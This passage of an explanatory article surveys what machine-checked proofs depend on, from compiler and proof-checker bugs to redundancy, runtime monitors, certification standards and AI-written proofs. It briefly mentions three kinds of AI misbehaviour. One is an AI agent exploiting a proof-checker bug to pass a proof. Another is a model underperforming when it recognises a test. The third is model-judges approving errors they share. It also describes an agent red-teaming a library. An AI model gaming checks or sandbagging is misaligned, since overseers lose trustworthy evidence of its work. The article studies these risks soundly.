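Singularity gave up the most compatibility, because its developers had to rewrite or adapt all the software they wanted to run. Users of seL4 can keep old software by running a whole copy of Linux in a partition, as the HACMS engineers did. The kernel then protects everything outside the partition, but it doesn't make Linux itself more reliable.

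Verification has slowed seL4 only a little. Its designers aimed for it to be at most 10 per cent slower than the fastest comparable kernels, according to the seL4 Foundation. In 2009 a one-way message took 224 cycles on a fast version that the team had not yet verified, compared with 206 on a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly code. Fisher and colleagues give 227 cycles for the version the team later proved correct. The seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet* now claims that seL4 is 2 to 10 times faster than comparable systems.

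The bigger sacrifice is features, because much of what people expect from an operating system, such as files and networking, lies outside the kernel. Someone has to write that code and decide whether to verify it. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel doesn't guarantee a secure system.

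New features also reach the verified versions slowly. In the comments on *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code*, Heiser said that the proofs for 64-bit Arm were incomplete and those for the mixed-criticality version were not fully funded. The 2026 results came several years later. The proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines, and every change to verified code has to pass them.

The seL4 Foundation says the kernel has been deployed continuously for over a decade. HACMS is the best-documented case, and DARPA also studied applying its methods to ground robots, military transport vehicles and satellites. The current funders suggest where demand is strongest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the confidentiality proof on 64-bit Arm, DARPA is funding the transfer of the mixed-criticality proof to that architecture, and Germany's Cyberagentur is paying for the multicore work. Proofcraft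 expects carmakers to need the mixed-criticality version.

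## What a machine-checked proof still depends on

The seL4 developers publish a list of what their proofs assume. Every proof about a program depends on such assumptions. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to hold for the real system. It includes the specification, the compiler, the program's libraries and operating system, the proof checker and the hardware. Researchers have found faults in all of these, but far more often in some than in others.

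### Bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet's developers used Dafny, and those of Verdi and Chapar used Rocq. In more than eight months of reading and testing the code, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

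| Where the bugs were | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol for keeping the servers consistent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer between the verified code and the network, disk and memory | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Most of the bugs in the last row were in unverified code that broke an assumption of the proofs. Verdi's server treated the result of each network read as a whole request, so it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. It also erased its old data snapshot before saving a new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's servers applied an update twice if the network duplicated a packet, which could overwrite newer data. One crash, however, was in code generated from a verified program. The proof did not cover stack limits, and a function that listed the log entries a server was missing ran out of stack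 memory when the server was more than 500,000 requests behind.

The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program. It stopped reading the verifier's output after the line that counted errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the solver had crashed. The solver that came with IronFleet crashed because its libraries were for the wrong type of processor. The build program therefore reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false.

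IronFleet's specification was too weak. A client that gets no reply may send its request again, and the server should recognise the repeat so that it doesn't, for example, add 1 to a counter twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification.

The zeros in the first row are impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four deployed systems without proofs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the deployed systems do much more and have many more users. But they also give a good reason to expect fewer bugs in verified code. A bug there can survive only if the specification or the verifier has a matching bug that hides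 it.

### A compiler with a proof

Most proofs are about source code, so a compiler bug can undo them. CompCert's developers proved a theorem called *semantic preservation* to rule this out. A program's observable behaviour consists of its inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it stops or runs forever. C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program calculates a function's arguments, so one source program can have several allowed behaviours. If B(P) is the set of behaviours that a program P can have, the theorem is roughly:

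If CompCert compiles S to assembly code A, and S has no undefined behaviour, then B(A) ⊆ B(S).

The CompCert compiler translates a program in a series of passes. The proof for each pass defines a relation between the states of the program before and after that pass, and shows that the relation continues to hold as the two versions run. Chaining these proofs gives a proof for the whole series.

If the source program S writes past the end of an array, its behaviour is undefined and the theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled code, so someone has to establish memory safety separately. The theorem also allows CompCert to reject a program, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The theorem doesn't cover running time or memory use.

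Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result and print it as a checksum. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The wrong-code bugs in CompCert, a formally verified compiler, were outside its proofs. Six were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source for the verified passes. One of these made CompCert evaluate −1 ≤ (1 && x) as false, although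 1 && x is always 0 or 1. Two other bugs arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor left out a 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, caught the oversized numbers.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the new development version and found no wrong-code errors, though they found some in every other compiler they tested. Csmith didn't generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the test covered only part of C. But its designers aimed it at the optimising passes, where they found bugs in every compiler except CompCert. This is strong evidence that CompCert did better because of its proofs.

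### The unverified edges of lean-zip

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems covers all data smaller than a gigabyte and every compression level:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

A compressor that returned its input unchanged could satisfy this equation, so it matters that the agents proved further theorems about the compression format and that lean-zip passed zlib's test suite. The equation also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that lean-zip's compressor didn't produce.

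In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes asking a Claude agent to attack the lean-zip library. The agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. It ran 105 million generated inputs in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover.

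One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. It didn't check the file size given in an archive's header, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made it try to allocate that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime allocated n + 24 bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could then write far past the end of a 23-byte block. This is the same kind of overflow as in the binary search, and it was in every version of Lean released up to then.

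The overflow doesn't make lean-zip's theorem false. The theorem is about lean-zip's mathematical definition, and a faulty runtime can make the compiled program behave differently from that definition. ammkrn explains in *Type Checking in Lean 4* that trusting a Lean proof requires trusting only the checker that accepted it, and that trusting a compiled program requires more.

### Soundness bugs in Lean's proof checker

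A *soundness bug* lets a proof checker accept a false theorem. People usually demonstrate such a bug by proving False, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a soundness bug in its proof checker, which Lean's developers call the kernel. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean users can define nested data types, such as a tree whose branches are stored in a list of trees. When the kernel translated these into simpler types, it dropped some arguments without checking them. An invalid argument among those dropped could lead to a proof of False. The developers received a report on 28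 July and posted a fix an hour later.

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda checked the arguments that the official checker skipped, but Kumar used a week-old version, and the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in it that nanoda's developers had already fixed.

Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then used AI models to search for more. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.34.0 describe three of the resulting fixes, which are the last three rows of this table. Lean4lean is a third checker, written in Lean itself.

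| Fault in the official checker or its runtime | Result with other checkers |
|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types | An old version of nanoda accepted the false proof, and lean4lean had the same fault |
| Several programming mistakes found soon afterwards | Nanoda caught all of them |
| Stored comparisons that made answers depend on the order of questions | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
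| A missing check on whether a type is a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof, but lean4lean probably didn't have the fault |
| A 32-bit counter that could overflow and cause a use-after-free | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

Bugs outside Lean's checker can also lead Lean to mark an invalid proof as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in a function that splits text.

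Exploiting the faults in the table takes a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. Those sources could include AI, since an agent under pressure to produce a proof might look for a bug in the checker instead. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls this concern theoretical. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

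### Several checkers, some of them verified

Lean's developers responded in October by shipping four more checkers with version 4.35.0: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command rechecks a project with all of them. A false proof then has to get past every checker, which normally requires a different bug in each and one proof that exploits all the bugs. The Csmith experiment offers some support for this approach, because Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. But checkers can still share mistakes. Lean4lean had the nested-types fault because its developer copied that part of the official checker's design.

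Con-leche comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of False. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof uses set theory to interpret everything con-leche accepts. Each type becomes a set, and each term of that type becomes a member of the set. False becomes the empty set, so a proof of False would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

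This argument assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent with an added axiom that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sizes. The argument also relies on the official Lean checker, which checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that checker could in principle have hidden a mistake.

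Con-leche is written in Lean, so it still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and to prove that the result, con-ron, refines con-leche's algorithm. A false proof that exploits a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to work against con-ron too. Con-leche is fast as well as verified. It checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds and executes 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official checker. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Lean users turned to con-leche to check it.

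*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues for a smaller logic instead. Isabelle derives data types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, outside its checker, so mistakes in those features can't lead to contradictions. Writing on 30 July, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main one had missed. Nanoda has since caught such errors, at least when people were deliberately looking for them. Paulson's argument for a smaller logic is stronger, because the Collatz bug was in the kind of feature that Isabelle keeps out of its checker. But a smaller logic would not have prevented the overflowing counter.

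### How to read "checked in Lean"

Even if every checker is right, a reader can misunderstand what it accepted. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask, especially about AI-written code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official checker?

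Buzzard illustrates the first question with a plausible but false formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

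Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups by the company Axiom depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, and he considers the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would often make such an intricate theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a proof offers less protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

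Compiling the code can also be a serious obstacle. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A proof can fail the third question if it leaves a gap, which Lean marks with the word `sorry`, or adds an axiom that assumes what it should prove. The tool comparator checks for both problems. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a software catalogue, it compares the submitted proof with a separate file that contains the intended statement. It confirms that the definitions behind the two statements are the same and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then runs the proof through Lean's checker. Comparator did not protect against the Collatz bug, and Lean (2026) advised people who check possibly malicious proofs to update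 nanoda as well.

*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own AI-written pages. Six checkers accepted all 26 files. But two files no longer compiled with the latest version of Lean, eight theorems now relied on an axiom that the pages said they avoided, and thirteen passages on the site claimed more than the files proved. The audit is small and the site was checking its own work, but it suggests that readers should worry more about the wording of a claim than about the proof checker.

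### Timing leaks in hardware

Most program proofs use a model of a processor that leaves out how long each instruction takes. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, uses the timing that these models omit. To save time, a processor predicts the outcome of a test, such as whether an array position is valid, and starts on the next instructions before the test finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it loaded in the meantime can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out secret data from differences in how long later reads take.

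A program can therefore check that every array index is in bounds, have a valid proof of memory safety, and still reveal data beyond the array's end. The proof holds for its model, just as seL4's confidentiality proof holds for a model without timing. Engineers can prove that a program's branches and memory addresses never depend on secret data, which closes many timing channels, but they still have to assume that the processor has no others.

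### What more work can and can't remove

Engineers can remove much of the trusted base by verifying more of it. CompCert's front end produced fewer bugs after its developer extended the proof, and Lean had a verified checker less than three months after the Collatz "disproof". Tests can cover much of what remains unverified. Fonseca and colleagues' tests for the code and tools around verified programs detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Engineers can also make hardware models more detailed, but nobody can prove that a physical chip matches its model.

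Tools can also help find weak specifications. Fonseca and colleagues wrote one that makes random changes to a program and reports those that still pass verification. Each change that passes shows that the program does something its specification doesn't require. In one of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed only 18 attempts on average to disable the recognition of repeated requests, and in another it needed about 8,000.

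A person still has to decide whether the specification should require the system to handle repeated requests. IronFleet's developers said they already knew about this gap, that their definition of correctness didn't cover repeated requests, and that the application using IronFleet could handle them. They added a comment to the code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues still count the gap as a bug, because applications generally expect a system like this to carry out each request exactly once. The two groups agreed about what the code did and what the proof established, so further proof couldn't have settled their disagreement.

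## Redundancy, monitors and certification

No proof covers everything a system depends on, so engineers also design systems to stay safe even when a part fails. One way is redundancy. Suppose a reactor's shutdown system has two channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. Both fail together only once in a million demands, but only if their failures are independent. Random hardware failures are often nearly independent, but the failures of Ariane 5's two guidance units were not, because both units ran the same software.

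### Several versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority result. A system with only two versions can still detect a disagreement. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. The Airbus A310's flap and slat control disconnected itself if the results of its two programs differed by too much, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its programs disagreed.

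Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with a carefully checked reference program's.

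Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. One version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together on about two tests, but they did so on 325.

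Several students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees.

Programmers don't need to communicate for this to happen. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two versions fail together on 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as independence predicts. In general, if θ is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, the probability that two versions both fail is

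E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E denotes the average over inputs. Independence gives only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The experiment used students and one small problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate a system's reliability by assuming that its versions fail independently, not that extra versions are useless. When advocates of the method objected, Knight and Leveson accused them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of misdescribing the work. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that nobody can test for independence at the low failure rates required of the most critical systems, because the joint failures are too rare to observe.

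### Several AI models voting

AI agents have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

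Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 56 per cent of all single-program failures. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419, because a vote can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

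In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve models and 224 programming problems to measure how much of the possible benefit voting achieves. Voting among five programs raised the proportion that passed every test from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share was 24 per cent when a single model had written all five programs.

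The same problem arises when models answer questions directly. If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, then N voters are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, thirty voters are worth fewer than two, and no number of voters is worth more than two. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested up to 30 copies each of 13 fairly small open models. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34 per cent of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54 per cent of the time. Voting captured almost none of that difference, because with many copies the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. Most of the models had to answer before reasoning, which lowered their scores, but the argument applies to any model.

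Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, while random choice would give 33 per cent. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had made them, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

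A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou estimated how differently 38 models produce text by compressing their responses together. Groups of five chosen to be diverse gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

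These correlations matter for safety because developers use models to check other models, and a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

A second component is less likely to share the first one's mistakes if it does a much simpler job, and it may also be simple enough to verify. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They run the fast one under a small verified supervisor, which lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The supervisor then checks that the list is in order, which takes a single pass. If the list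 is out of order, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the answer is always correct.

An aircraft controller is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether a command is right. Sha's *Simplex* architecture instead checks whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. It has a complex unverified controller, a simple verified backup, and a decision module that switches between them. Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller is based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

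The switching rule depends on the difference between an acceptable state and a recoverable one. A car heading for a wall is in an acceptable state as long as it has not hit the wall. But at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so its state is recoverable only if the wall is at least that far away. More generally, a recoverable set R contains only acceptable states, and the backup keeps the system in R from any starting state in R.

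*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) sets out the rule as an algorithm. When the complex controller proposes a command u in state x, the module predicts the next state, F(x, u). If F(x, u) is in R, the system carries out u; otherwise, the backup takes over.

A system that starts in R therefore stays in R. The module accepts a command only after checking that it leads to a state in R, and the backup's command leads to a state in R by the definition of R. So R works like a loop invariant, and the proof requires no assumptions about the complex controller, which could be a neural network or a person.

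The module has to check the next state, not the current one. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The module makes a decision every tenth of a second, and the car covers 2 metres between decisions. At 41 metres from the wall, one more step at the same speed would leave 39 metres, so the module brakes and the car stops a metre short. A module that checked only the current state would allow that step, because 41 is more than 40, and would then brake too late.

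Engineers therefore have to prove that the backup keeps the system in R and that the module never lets it leave. Sha adds that the backup must always run in time and that faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the module or the backup. An isolating kernel such as seL4 can prevent that corruption. The proof also assumes that the sensors are right and that F describes the real system. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop, and a module designed for 40 will let it crash.

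Engineers allow for such errors by shrinking R. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long each step lasts. But with a cautious region, the system switches to the backup too often, and calculating a more exact region while the system runs takes computing power that small devices may lack, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup's plans at run time, so the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed.

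Needless interventions can make a monitor useless, just as missed ones can. The F-16 fighter has a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and dropped from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its designers let it act only when a pilot would have less than about 1.5 seconds left to react. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot said during its development that a single false alarm would probably make pilots turn it off.

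*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large learned models. But the decision module often relies on such models for its information about the world. If a camera network misses a pedestrian, the module will judge the road safe even if its own logic is correct. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report their uncertainty and to output "unknown" when their assumptions fail, but this is a research agenda, and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. For a chatbot that gives advice, it is hard even to define a recoverable state.

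### The levels of DO-178C

Regulators need some way to decide whether all this is good enough. For software on airliners they mostly rely on DO-178C, a standard from 2011 that sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition's independent effect on its decision |
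| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No structural coverage |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No structural coverage |

The standard requires evidence about how developers wrote and checked the software. It doesn't require them to demonstrate a failure rate, because that would take billions of hours of testing at Level A. Under a supplement, DO-333, developers can use formal proofs in place of some tests.

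The Level A coverage rule is stricter than it looks. Suppose an alarm sounds if the aircraft is low and either the wheels or the flaps are up. The tests have to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome while the other two stay the same. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

| Low | Wheels up | Flaps up | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
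| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

Developers have to derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests reach. Code that the tests don't reach may not serve any stated requirement. Developers also have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement.

The program that runs a neural network can meet these demands, because a line that multiplies inputs by weights is easy to trace to a requirement. The weights can't meet them, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight implements, and removing every weight that can't be traced to a requirement would remove the whole network. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that the training data specify a learned component, and training examples are not requirements in the sense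 of DO-178C.

By contrast, a neural network can satisfy structural coverage too easily. Running a typical network on one image executes nearly every line of the program, so a single test can give almost complete statement coverage. Testers could instead count each neuron as a decision, since many types are either on or off for a given input. But a few images might then switch every neuron both ways, even though 1,000 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off combinations.

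### Standards for learned components

The newer standards replace these demands with requirements on data and training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. Its March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model separately from the program that runs on the aircraft. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning its work on trustworthy AI into formal aviation rules.

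SAE International and EUROCAE, the industry bodies that write many aviation standards, have been developing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Its drafts focus on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, which avoids having a component that changes in service. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. It extends older standards on malfunctions, and on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but doesn't perform well enough, to cover AI. It also calls for an argument, with evidence, that the AI component is safe.

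None of this replaces traceability for a regulator. A network can still rely on an accidental pattern in the images even when the data cover every listed weather condition. The National Academies call for a new engineering discipline and for research on detecting such patterns. They also judge that existing verification methods can't scale far enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The certified bounds that researchers can prove for smaller networks might fill part of the gap.

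### Safety cases

Where a fixed list of objectives doesn't fit, developers can write their own *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim might be that a delivery robot will not injure anyone in a particular warehouse. The argument divides this into smaller claims, such as that the robot always stops in time and that nobody can enter through the loading door. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a proof, a test or an inspection.

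*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why safety cases are harder to build for frontier models. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Often there is no certified system to compare the model with, so developers argue instead that it is no worse than current practice, which may itself be poor. When a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may also change the model after the safety case is written.

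One adaptation is the *inability argument*, which claims that a model can't do serious harm because it lacks the skill. For example, developers might list the steps of a cyberattack, build tests for each and show that the model fails them. This depends on the testers getting the model's best performance, and a model that recognises a test may underperform. The argument also stops holding as models improve. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update safety cases whenever new test results or operating data arrive.

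Critics object that safety cases can become paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades, and they left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. Nancy Leveson, of the 27-version experiment, has similarly objected that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

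Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and involving the people who operate the equipment. A written argument also gives outsiders something definite to challenge. But on the Nimrod, both the customer and the independent adviser accepted the case without properly reading the reports, which showed that work was unfinished. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check the cases that AI developers write. Those reviewers would need the time and access to look for counterevidence, and the power to reject a case.

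## Proofs written by AI

The author of a machine-checked proof matters much less than the author of a safety case, whose reviewers have to consider who wrote it and what they may have overlooked. A proof checker applies the same rules to every step, whoever wrote the proof. If a language model's proof passes and proves the right theorem, people can use it without trusting the model.

### Propose, check and retry

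An AI agent writes a proof, runs the checker, reads the error message and revises the proof, as many times as it takes. Suppose it has to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. By definition, to reverse a list that starts with h and continues with t, a program reverses t and puts h at the end. The agent tries induction. It proves the claim for the empty list, then assumes it for t and tries to prove it for h followed by t. The checker accepts the first part but gets stuck on the second, with this left to prove:

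reverse(reverse(t) ++ [h]) = [h] ++ t

Here ++ joins two lists. The agent may assume that reverse(reverse(t)) = t, but it can't use this yet because the left-hand side has h added to the end of reverse(t). The message shows that the agent needs a fact about reversing a list with an element added at the end, so it separately proves that reverse(l ++ [x]) = [x] ++ reverse(l). Applying this turns the left-hand side into [h] ++ reverse(reverse(t)), and the assumption completes the proof.

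The checker also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once 99.5 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Without a checker, somebody would have to work out which of the 50 was right. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's test, voting among more copies gained almost nothing, whereas a reliable checker would pick out a right answer whenever at least one copy had found it.

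Models have improved quickly at writing proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a Microsoft team later used models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in F*, producing more than 100,000 lines of proof in weeks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude then worked largely autonomously on that theorem for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

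*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) tested models on vericoding, which means writing both a program and a proof that it meets a given formal specification. The programs were small. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, and Dafny's solver fills in many proof steps that a Lean user has to write out. These scores are from September 2025, and a year later models were writing proofs about whole compiled libraries.

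### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification start-up Theorem published the largest study so far of proofs written by AI. The researchers used existing open-source libraries, whose developers had never written formal specifications, so they took the specifications from fuzz tests.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source libraries continuously with generated inputs. Each test has an *entry point*, a short piece of code that passes whatever bytes it receives to the library. For a library that reads images, it might look like this:

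```
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
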